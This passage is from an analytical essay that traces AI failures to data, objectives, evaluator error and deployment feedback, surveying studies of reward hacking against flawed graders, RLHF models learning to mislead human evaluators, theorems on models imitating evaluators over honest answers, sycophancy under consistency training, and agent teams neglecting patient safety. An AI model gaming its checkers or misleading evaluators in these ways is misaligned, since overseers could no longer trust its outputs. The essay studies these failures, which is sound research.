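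The newer experiments are good evidence that general-purpose models apply lessons from narrow training far beyond it. But in nearly all of them, researchers supplied bad answers or rewarded exploits. The 2025 report's judgement concerned correct feedback, so it still looks about right, though the popular chemistry answers may be an exception. Shah and colleagues had already acknowledged that many of their examples were designed to produce the effect and so are little evidence of how likely it is.

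### A source or an outcome

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization is a natural category, with distinct causes and distinct problems. The problems are distinct, since a competent agent with the wrong goal can do far more harm than a confused one, but the causes are less distinct. Shah and colleagues trace every kind of misgeneralization to inductive bias and chance, and these also explain the errors of the model with two weights, which had no goal.

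A case counts as goal misgeneralization because of the behaviour that follows, so the term names an outcome, much as "healthy worker effect" names a pattern in death rates that either confounding or selection can produce. This is a reason not to list goal misgeneralization as a source, though DeepMind did so in 2025. Its causes are training that leaves the goal ambiguous, a learner that settles on the wrong one, and a new situation in which the intended and learned goals lead to different behaviour. The data-or-objective account covers ambiguous training but not the learner.

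The name is still useful because it helps developers be wary of an obvious fix. When a system fails in a new situation, they would normally try to make it more capable there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that greater capability can make the outcome worse if the system already has the wrong goal.

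## Proofs and experiments on evaluators who make mistakes

Goal misgeneralization in the strict sense starts from correct feedback, but much real feedback is wrong because evaluators make mistakes. A hurried rater approves an answer that only sounds right, or a test program passes code with a bug. The two-source account can count such mistakes as bad data, a bad objective or both, as it can with chatbot raters' preferences. Whether this classification is enough depends largely on whether the evaluator makes the same mistakes about every system.

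### How errors can reverse a ranking

Suppose an evaluator accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. Models A and B differ only in how often they are right. Model C is no more accurate than B, but its wrong answers are persuasive, so the evaluator accepts 40 per cent of them.

| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers accepted | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% |
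| B | 60% | 10% | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70% |

The evaluator ranks A above B, which is right, and C above A, which is wrong. In general, if the evaluator accepts a share s of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, a model with accuracy θ gets an approval rate of

f + (s − f)θ

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automated graders, uses an equivalent formula to analyse rewards. When s and f are the same for every model and s is larger than f, the more accurate model always gets more approval. Here s − f is 0.8, so the 10-point accuracy gap between A and B becomes an 8-point approval gap in the same direction. If s equals f, approval doesn't depend on accuracy, and if s is smaller than f, the less accurate model gets more approval.

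The rule does not hold for C because C has its own value of f. C overtakes A when the evaluator accepts more than 30 per cent of C's wrong answers. Epidemiologists would call this differential error, because the chance of misjudging an answer depends on which model wrote it.

By the same arithmetic, replacing a wrong answer with a correct one raises the chance of approval by 80 percentage points, while making the wrong answer persuasive raises it by only 30. Training would therefore reward accuracy more than persuasion wherever the model can answer correctly. If a question is too hard for the model, persuasion is the only way left to raise the chance of approval.

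### Human evaluators before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training produces models like C. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training a chatbot on people's preferences. The study used two models with 7 billion weights each, which was small even in 2024. One read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve difficult algorithmic problems.

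For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, but evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests. Each problem came with an average of 34 tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest.

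The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, earned more for correct verdicts, and didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
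| Questions, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, while correctness hardly changed. In the first case, evaluators ended up making more mistakes than they would have by tossing a coin. The last column covers only the items that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed can't explain the increase. The evaluators didn't stop trying either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote, although the model had never seen those tests.

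Wen and colleagues also trained a version with a reward for true correctness. It became more accurate, and when it was wrong it misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning alone, caused the problem. The exact figures apply to small models and hurried evaluators. Groups of people with no time limit produced the correct answers to the reading questions, so people could do better on the same material with more time.

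### Automated graders

Developers now leave much of this judging to programs. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a checker compares the model's final answer with a reference answer, or runs its code against a set of tests. Gupta and Joshi find that the typical mistake depends on what the checker examines. When programs that compare answers make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as "0.5" where the reference has "1/2". In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5 per cent were correct. The mistake is more often to accept a wrong answer when the checker is a test suite or a language model, and some language models approved a response consisting of a single colon.

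Training can tolerate many random errors. In one experiment in the survey, the researchers reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, which reduces s − f to 0.2. The model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.82 to 72.02 per cent, compared with 75.85 per cent when all the rewards were correct. But a different model collapsed when they reversed only 30 per cent, so the formula doesn't predict every result.

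Errors that follow a pattern can do much more damage. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on long sums with decimals, for which a perfect checker is easy to write, and deliberately added mistakes to the checker. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. They then made the checker accept any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and stopped improving at 64.3 per cent correct, against 85.6 per cent with a correct checker. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and make up its output, and accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent.

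The two words had such different effects because they accompanied different behaviour. Egashira and colleagues measured whether outputs containing a given phrase were truly better or worse than the model's other outputs for the same question. Rewarding a common phrase that appeared in worse outputs usually led to collapse. When the phrase appeared in better outputs, accuracy rose for a while and then stalled, because the model stops learning once every output earns the full reward.

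The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome well. In one variant, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the correct one, whether too high or too low, and accuracy stalled. In another, it accepted close answers only on one side of the correct one. This halved the range of wrong answers that earned a reward, but the results were worse, probably because the model was learning to consistently overestimate or underestimate. Rejecting correct answers did less harm than accepting wrong ones. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

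A grader's faults can cause the same collapse even when nobody planted them. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against a language-model judge that gave answers too much credit for their opening words. Eventually 94 per cent of the model's outputs were the phrase "Thought Process:".

But models don't exploit every fault. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used programming tasks with two sets of tests: the original set, with about three tests per task, which some wrong programs pass, and a second set with about 105 extra tests per task. Zhang trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 250 of the tasks, rewarding it in some runs for passing the original tests and in others for passing the extra ones. Everything else was the same, including the five random seeds, and Zhang had registered the main analysis in advance.

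The original tests inflated the measured reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on new tasks the models trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower than the others. According to the analysis, a gap of more than 0.75 points is unlikely. About half of the wrongly rewarded programs had real bugs, and most of the rest failed the extra tests for other reasons. The share of undeserved rewards did not grow over 400 training steps, and the model already wrote the same wrong programs before training. Zhang concludes that training probably favoured errors the model already made rather than teaching it to exploit the tests.

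One likely reason for the difference is that a model gains far more from learning a word that fools the checker on every question than from learning a particular wrong program that passes a weak test suite on one task. In the 2024 experiment, programs also earned reward by passing a few easy tests, and the evaluators' errors increased. But that experiment used a larger model and harder problems, and it measured errors made by people. Zhang's result may not hold for larger models or longer training.

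An evaluator can also make more mistakes about one model than another even if neither was trained against it. According to Gupta and Joshi, one judge without reference answers caught 68 per cent of wrong answers from weak models but only 17 per cent from strong ones. In the approval formula, f was therefore 0.32 for the weak models and 0.83 for the strong ones.

### Two theorems about imitating the evaluator

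Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, ask whether any way of training on feedback can guarantee an honest system. They use causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with extra nodes for decisions and rewards. An agent answers questions about facts, some of which its developers can't observe. An answer is honest if the agent considers it the most probable one. The evaluator forms a best guess from whatever it can see, and the agent earns 1 point if its answer matches that guess and 0 if not. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an "evaluation simulator".

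The first theorem states that if evaluators make learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent can observe, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. An agent is robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward in every situation under consideration. The proof is that the agent earns reward only by matching the evaluator's verdict, so where the most probable verdict and the most probable truth differ, it maximizes its expected reward by giving the verdict.

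For example, suppose an agent labels programs as correct or faulty and gets one point each time an engineer approves the label. Programs of a certain kind always contain a fault, and the engineer misses it 80 per cent of the time. For these programs, the label "correct" gets 0.8 points on average and "faulty" gets 0.2, so the most capable agent answers "correct" although it has good evidence of a fault. If the engineer instead misjudges 40 per cent of all programs at random, labelling a faulty program "faulty" gets 0.6 points on average and "correct" gets 0.4, so the agent scores highest by labelling it honestly.

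For a yes-or-no question whose answer the agent knows, then, the agent can learn a mistake only if the evaluator is wrong more than half the time on some recognizable kind of question. If one program in 80 is deceptive and the engineer makes mistakes only on those, the theorem applies even though the overall error rate is only 1 per cent. It doesn't apply to random errors at a rate of 40 per cent. This agrees with the arithmetic experiments, in which the pattern of errors mattered more than their rate.

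In the second theorem, the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. Honest answers and imitations of the evaluator then earn the same reward throughout training. If the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that it might return any of them as far as the developers know, it may return the imitator. This is the same kind of tie as in CoinRun. Even if every label from the engineer is correct, the agent may still learn to predict what the engineer would say, and nobody would notice until it met programs with faults too subtle for the engineer.

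The second theorem shows that training may produce an imitator, but not how likely this is. The result depends mostly on the assumption of indifference, so it would not apply to a method with a reliable inductive bias towards honest answers. Friedl and colleagues do not offer such a method. The theorem also covers only training that depends solely on the agent's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers might avoid the problem by basing feedback on interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity, which could help to tell an honest agent from an imitator when their answers are the same.

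Other assumptions make the setting simpler than practice. One is that the agent earns the highest possible reward in every situation, which no real system does. Another is that the agent and the developers think about the world in terms of the same variables, so that every question has a clear meaning for both. The first theorem holds for "almost all" environments in which the best way to answer depends on the state of the world and the answer affects nothing except the reward.

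This last condition rules out persuasion, because the evaluator's guess is the same whatever the agent answers. In the 2024 experiments, by contrast, the model's arguments changed what people believed. The theorem therefore covers an agent that predicts mistakes the evaluator would make anyway, but not model C, which causes mistakes. An agent that can do both has more ways to get undeserved reward, so allowing persuasion would probably make honesty harder to ensure.

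### Whether the objective covers evaluator error

There is a strong case for counting evaluator error as a bad objective. When Wen and colleagues replaced the flawed reward with true correctness, most of the harm disappeared, as the counterfactual definition of a source requires. The first theorem also supports this, because the imitator does exactly what it is rewarded for.

A defender of the two-source account can explain why the error rate depends on the model. An automated grader with fixed rules gives the same verdict on the same answer, whichever model wrote it, so its false-positive rate changes only because different models write different answers. On this view, a grader that accepts any answer containing "python" is like the reward that led a soccer robot to vibrate next to the ball, and a rising error rate is a sign of ordinary specification gaming.

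As an account of what happens in training, I think this is mostly right, but it puts two different faults under one heading.

Gupta and Joshi separate verifier error, where the grader misapplies the right criteria, from specification error, where the criteria themselves are wrong. One study in their survey trained models on written criteria for good answers. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that the answers didn't actually meet grew from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With a strong judge, it didn't grow. The strong judge had dealt with the verifier error, but the criteria were still wrong: judges that ignored them preferred the original model's answers for 78.4 per cent of prompts.

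The failure in the second theorem is harder to classify under the objective, because all the rewards in training are correct. The evaluator's limits still matter, since developers can't include questions that the evaluator would get wrong without making some of the feedback incorrect. But the outcome depends on which of two equally rewarded policies the learner settles on, so the learner is also a source of the failure.

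### Remedies that leave the goal alone

When an evaluator makes mistakes, the developer needs a better way to recognize when a model has achieved the goal. The goal itself, such as correct programs, may already be right, in which case the developer doesn't have to restate it as they would a badly specified one.

Better evidence is the most direct remedy. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose existence astronomers could only infer from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Evaluators can get more time, more tests or better instruments. They can also get help from other models, which might break a task into parts, write test cases or criticize an answer. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had rarely tried these methods on subtle and misleading errors.

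If a perfect checker exists but is impractical to use at every step, developers can use it occasionally. In the arithmetic experiments, using it at every tenth step was enough for most runs that would have stalled to make slow progress instead. Preventing a collapse required a perfect check at every second step, and even then the model usually kept producing the phrase that fooled the faulty checker.

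Adding more evaluators helps only if they make different mistakes. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain mathematical assumptions, a reward model can separate what all the evaluators value from the irrelevant features that influence only some of them. The method can't remove a bias that every evaluator shares. If they all prefer longer answers, their choices look the same as if longer answers really were better. Automated evaluators may be too similar for this to work well. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading ones together provided only about as much information as two independent evaluators.

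### Errors in the test itself

Evaluators also judge finished systems, where their mistakes can do harm without affecting training. A company that chose among A, B and C by approval would release C. Its customers would have received fewer wrong answers if it had chosen correctly, so the evaluator is a source of the extra errors under the counterfactual definition. This can happen even if nothing is wrong with the data or objective used to train any of the three models.

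The usual remedy is a validation sample, a set of answers that more reliable judges have also marked. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using such a sample to estimate the judge's error rates and then correcting the score. Rearranging the approval formula gives

θ = (approval − f) / (s − f)

For model A, this is (0.66 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 70 per cent, which is correct. For model C, the same error rates give (0.70 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 75 per cent, which is further from the true 60 per cent than the raw approval rate of 70 per cent. The correction works for C only with C's own false-positive rate of 0.4, which gives (0.70 − 0.4) / 0.5, or 60 per cent.

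This is why *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) advises calibrating every pair of model and judge separately. In its tests, judges overstated or understated accuracy by different amounts for different models, and they understated the accuracy of models better than themselves. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing two models goes wrong more easily than scoring one, because the same calibration may not suit both. A judge may also be less reliable on some parts of a test than on others, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a version of the correction that allows for this.

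Separate calibration takes a lot of labelling. With a sample of 100 of C's wrong answers, the estimate of its false-positive rate would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With that margin, C's corrected accuracy could be anywhere from about 50 to 67 per cent, even if every other number were exact. The method also requires someone who can reliably mark the sample, so it can't be used for facts that nobody can check.

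A separate judge for the final test gives less protection than it seems to. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a stronger "gold-standard" judge, trained chatbots against the small judges, and then scored the chatbots with the gold-standard judge. When the small judges gave a score immediately, the problem was easy to see, because their scores for the chatbots rose while the gold-standard judge's scores fell. When the small judges reasoned before scoring, both sets of scores rose, but some of the chatbots had learned to write answers that earned high scores without doing what the user asked. The same strategy also earned high scores from a different judge on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, where a model with 8 billion weights ranked above several leading models.

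Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Liu and colleagues found the trick in their experiment by reading the outputs. That works when the fault is obvious to a human reader, but Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few examples by eye can be misled just as any other evaluator can.

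## Studies of AI systems that change their own inputs

Deployment feedback is the effect of a system's outputs on the people or data it will later encounter or learn from. People act on a model's outputs, and their actions produce the data the model receives next. This is hard to fit into the two-source account, because the outcome can get steadily worse even when the data is accurate and the model does well on its objective.

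### A prediction that changes its outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Its first example is a bank that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default. If the estimate is high, the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose that 20 per cent of borrowers default when the bank uses no model, and that using a model which predicts a default rate of θ changes the actual rate to

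0.2 + 0.5·θ

The bank trains its first model on the old records, so the model predicts 0.2. Once the model is in use, the default rate is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.3. A model retrained on the new records predicts 0.3, which raises the rate to 0.35, and the next one predicts 0.35, which raises the rate to 0.375. Each round halves the remaining distance to 0.4. The process settles there because a prediction of 0.4 produces a default rate of 0.4.

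At that point the model passes every ordinary check. The records are accurate, the prediction matches them, and no other prediction would fit them better. But twice as many borrowers default as before the bank had a model.

Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning that it is the best model for the data its own use produces. Retraining it just returns the same model. A performatively optimal model is the one with the lowest loss when every candidate is judged on the data that it would itself produce. If D(θ) is the distribution of the data z while model θ is in use, the definitions are

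- stable: θ_S minimizes E[ℓ(θ, z)], with z drawn from D(θ_S)
- optimal: θ_O minimizes E[ℓ(θ, z)], with z drawn from D(θ)

In the loan example, a prediction θ has an average squared error of 0.2 + 0.1·θ on the data that results from using it. The error is 0.24 at the stable point and 0.2 for a model that predicts no defaults. That model is badly calibrated, since a fifth of its borrowers default, but its error is lower because it doesn't cause any extra defaults.

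Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. The weaker the response, the closer the stable point must be to the optimum. If the response is abrupt, there may be no stable point. For example, if a traffic app predicts a jam, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. The retrained app then predicts a clear road, everybody takes it, and it jams. In one of their mathematical examples, retraining alternates in the same way between predictions of 1 and 0 forever.

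These results are theorems, and the accompanying experiment is a simulation. It starts from real credit records but assumes a rule for how applicants change their behaviour in response to the model, so it doesn't measure how strongly a real bank's borrowers respond. Whether the effect is trivial or serious depends on the strength of that response. Comparing predictions with outcomes won't reveal that strength either, because a predictor can shape the data and still appear accurate. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes how to find such predictors, whose predictions no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes.

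### Patrols that decide which crimes enter the data

The bank's model changes what borrowers do, but a model can also change only what gets recorded. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies programs that use past crime records to decide where to send police. Officers record crimes where they patrol, and those records influence where police are sent next.

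Ensign and colleagues modelled predictive policing with an urn of coloured balls, one colour for neighbourhood A and another for B. Each day the police draw a ball, send an officer to the neighbourhood of that colour and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. Suppose a visit uncovers a crime 10 per cent of the time in A and 11 per cent of the time in B. Patrols in proportion to crime would give B 52.4 per cent of the visits, but the researchers prove that B's share approaches 100 per cent. If the two crime rates are equal, the shares settle at a random level that depends on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start.

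Residents also report crimes, regardless of where officers are. If reports and discoveries get equal weight, the paper's formula puts B's share at 53.6 per cent, which is nearly right. The runaway feedback therefore depends on the system's data coming mostly from officers' discoveries. However, this calculation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues note considerable evidence that they don't. In a simulation of PredPol, a commercial program that Los Angeles and other cities had used, the forecasts went wrong even with many resident reports.

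Their remedy is to discard some of the discovered crimes. If 90 per cent of patrols go to one neighbourhood, the police drop 90 per cent of the crimes they discover there and 10 per cent of those they discover in the other. With this filter, the urn converges to the true ratio of crime rates, and PredPol's forecasts fluctuated around it. The filter resembles the weighting that epidemiologists use to correct for selection bias, and it has the same weakness, because a neighbourhood that no officer visits has no discovered crimes to weight.

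All of this evidence comes from mathematics and simulation. Ensign and colleagues used historical records and estimates of drug use from Oakland, California, but did not observe any city's patrols.

### Models that learn from their own outputs

A more direct loop arises when one model writes the text that the next model learns from. Suppose a simple language model learns how often each word occurs in a text of 1,000 words, then writes 1,000 words for the next model to learn from. A word that occurred once in the original text has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in the new one. If it doesn't appear, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model in the chain can produce it.

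In 2023, Shumailov and colleagues gave the name model collapse to this kind of degeneration, which they had seen in several types of model, including language models, when each generation trained on the output of the one before. The finding caused some alarm because the web was filling up with generated text. But the worst results depended on throwing the old data away. In 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that if developers keep the original data and add each generation's output to it, the error stays within a fixed limit. In the word-counting example, the rare word then never disappears, and all the later generations together add less than two-thirds as much variance to its frequency as a single round of replacement does. Keeping old data is therefore a fairly simple defence against total collapse, although these results also come from laboratory experiments and theory.

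A model that learns from its own outputs can change in other ways besides losing rare words. In consistency training, developers train a model to agree with itself, for instance by having it answer a question several times and training it on the answer it is most confident in. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, June 2026) reports tests of seven such methods on 108 models that had first been trained to misbehave in specific ways. Across all seven methods, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) fell in 63 per cent of runs, and emergent misalignment fell in 72 per cent. Sycophancy fell in only 25 per cent of runs and rose in most.

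Africa and Mani's explanation is that consistency training strengthens whatever a model already does consistently. The sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely. A control experiment supports part of this explanation. Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 percentage points when models trained on a single answer of their own to each question, without selection or refinement, but rose by 7.8 points when they trained on drafts they had revised themselves. However, a model's scores for its answers were mostly poor predictors of which answers were misaligned, so picking the top-scoring answer can't explain most of the effects.

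In this experiment, the training data came partly from the model's earlier faults. The same procedure would have produced different data with a different starting model, though someone could still call the data bad. In one comparison, the training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in base models and left it almost unchanged in versions that had already been instruction-trained. Africa and Mani used laboratory models and a single round of training, so they didn't test whether the effect compounds.

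### Chatbots and their users

A chatbot's replies affect what the user types next, and so affect its own later inputs. Someone with a vague idea for an essay may ask for a draft, receive a polished one, and spend the rest of the conversation adjusting it. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this anchoring, because the first suggestion becomes a reference point that is hard to leave. They trace such failures partly to training that rewards immediate compliance, which fits the two-source account. But they also blame users' preference for quick results, the single text box that encourages one-shot requests, and subscriptions that make each extra prompt feel free.

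Jo and colleagues' paper is a position paper. It draws on earlier research and tests two existing training methods on a handful of scenarios, but doesn't measure how users' thinking changes over time. A stronger test would vary a chatbot's or recommender's behaviour at random, follow what its users did next, and examine the model trained on the results. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o used ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward. This is a deployed case of users' reactions entering training, but it covers only that part of the loop.

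### Failures between agents

One AI system's output can also become another's input. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, using the same model for every agent. In each team, one agent managed the project and divided the work among eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. This was impossible because even perfect selection would have cost about $1,445, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

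Teams generally chose less safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's results on its own, or in a team on a different task, therefore poorly predicted how a team would do.

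Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Averaged over the models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams' programs. The difference fell to 4 points after adjustment for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and attempted a fix. This adjustment could mislead if something else, such as a good early design, made a run both safer and more likely to include a test. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

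The model's training was the same in both conditions, so it can't explain the difference between them. The conditions differed in how the work was organized, and reorganizing it helped. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and to have the manager write a safety specification. Peer review and group chats were unreliable. A defender of the two-source account could answer that different training would also have helped, by teaching agents to look beyond their own part of a job. That is plausible, but Srinivasan and colleagues point out that keeping to an assigned task is often sensible, because an agent that takes the initiative outside it can do harm of its own.

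The case for a separate source is stronger when each agent serves a different person. Suppose four agents share a budget of 100 units, and each has a job that is worthless unless it gets 40. If they all start and use the budget equally, each gets 25 and no job is finished, whereas a single coordinator would complete two. Each agent did what its user asked, and changing only one of them to hold back would not have helped, because the other three would have got only 33 each. Two would have to hold back before anyone benefited.

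Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, found real models failing in much this way. In one of their four simulated environments, four to sixteen agents acting for researchers shared a limited computing budget. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 64 per cent for one agent serving all the researchers. Larger teams did worse, and their low scores were associated with spending on work they never finished. Many agents never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen.

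In another environment, agents placed a group order or booking in which one user had a particular request. Someone almost always sent that request to the agent that completed the purchase, but the agent had the message in front of it when it paid in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with the same models and user goals, but changed the ordering software to block payment until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, the agents met the request in 73 per cent of reruns, compared with 46 per cent without the change.

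In a simulated clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages (81 per cent) than with them (69.5 per cent), perhaps because they could still share notes on patients. The messaging teams did better than the coordinator when clearer instructions told agents to book urgent patients for the same day and to act on information that reached them through someone else. So the coordinator's advantage depends on what the agents are told and what the software lets them do. Both of these agent studies were controlled experiments, and neither observed teams in ordinary use.

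### Whether feedback is only distribution shift

A defender of the two-source account could reply that feedback causes distribution shift, because it makes the data in use differ from the training data, and that distribution shift is a data problem. Perdomo and colleagues agree with the first claim. They say that performativity shows up as distribution shift when developers ignore it, and that the routine response is to retrain.

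In the loan example, retraining drives the harm. If the bank deletes every record made since it adopted the model and trains a new one on the older records, the new model predicts 0.2. The default rate then rises to 0.3, and further retraining leads back to 0.4. A bank that never retrained would keep predicting 0.2, and its default rate would stay at 0.3. Its model would be less accurate, but fewer of its borrowers would default.

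Suppose instead that a recession had raised the default rate to 0.4 and that predictions had no effect on it. The records could look the same, but retraining would be right. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) therefore treats detecting drift caused by a model's own predictions as a separate problem. The bank could tell the two cases apart by charging some randomly chosen borrowers the ordinary interest rate and counting how many default.

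The reply is more convincing for the policing model than for the bank. In the policing model, the true crime rates never change and the records misrepresent them, so filtering the records is enough, whereas the bank's records contain no such error to filter out. But the policing filter has to run at every step and use the current patrol shares, so the developers need a rule for collecting data rather than a single corrected dataset.

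A defender can turn to the objective instead. If training judged each model on the data that the model would itself produce, the bank would choose a prediction of 0, and the default rate would stay at 20 per cent. But that result is partly luck. Suppose borrowers respond slightly more strongly, so that the default rate is 0.2 + 0.6·θ:

| Prediction | Default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
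| 0 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.20 |

Retraining now settles at 0.5, which has the largest error of any prediction. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a similar case, in which methods for finding a stable point end up at the worst one available. Judging each prediction on the data it produces avoids 0.5 but rates 0 and 1 equally, although four times as many people default at 1. A model can reduce its error by making people more predictable, whether or not that is good for them.

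So the objective has to count the defaults themselves, and then it would select 0. The defender is right that such an objective exists, but to use it the bank has to know how borrowers would respond to models it hasn't tried, which Perdomo and colleagues expect developers generally won't know. The bank could also charge everybody the same interest rate, whatever the model predicts. That would break the loop without changing the model, its data or its objective, so by the counterfactual definition the bank's use of the predictions is a source of the extra defaults.

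DeepMind's scheme, from Shah and colleagues, handles this by not counting causes in the deployment setting as misalignment. The loan model is a good argument for this distinction, because nobody who inspected it at 0.4 would find anything wrong.

The line is harder to apply to teams of agents. Shah and colleagues define structural risks as harms that changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented. The four agents with the shared budget fit this definition exactly. The sepsis teams fit it less well, because giving a single agent responsibility for safety often closed much of the gap. Shah and colleagues also describe structural risks as slow enough to leave plenty of time for a response, and as hard for a developer to address because they often call for new norms or institutions. But a team of agents can finish its work before anyone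 looks at it, and whoever runs the system can add a safety lead or a block on payment.

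## Three failures traced to their causes

Researchers can't rerun a fatal crash with one thing changed, as they could an experiment. But investigators sometimes record enough about a real failure to apply the test for a source to each contributing cause, by asking whether changing it alone would have prevented the harm. Such accounts exist for a road death, a chatbot update that its developer withdrew, and a series of unintended actions by an AI model on real websites.

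Each cause can then go under data, objective, inductive bias, misgeneralization, evaluator error, deployment or none of these. "Deployment" here covers how people set up, supervise and use a system, which is broader than deployment feedback. Choosing a category requires interpretation, even where the facts are well established.

### The Uber collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system was travelling at about 45 mph in Tempe, Arizona. It struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. Brian Christian was discussing this crash when he gave his version of the two-source account.

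The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own records. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
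| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her in good time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not use her past movement to work out her direction. It relied instead on the goal it assigned to that type of object. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along the lane, but it assigned no goal to an unknown object and treated it as stationary.

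Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no assigned goal either, because Uber's design made no allowance for jaywalking. The software could still have predicted her path from her movement if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. The NTSB gives the missing allowance for jaywalking as one reason. That is a little puzzling, since the same report says the software could identify pedestrians but didn't give them the goal of jaywalking. A lack of training examples of people pushing bicycles across roads might also explain the error, but the NTSB does not describe the classifier's training data.

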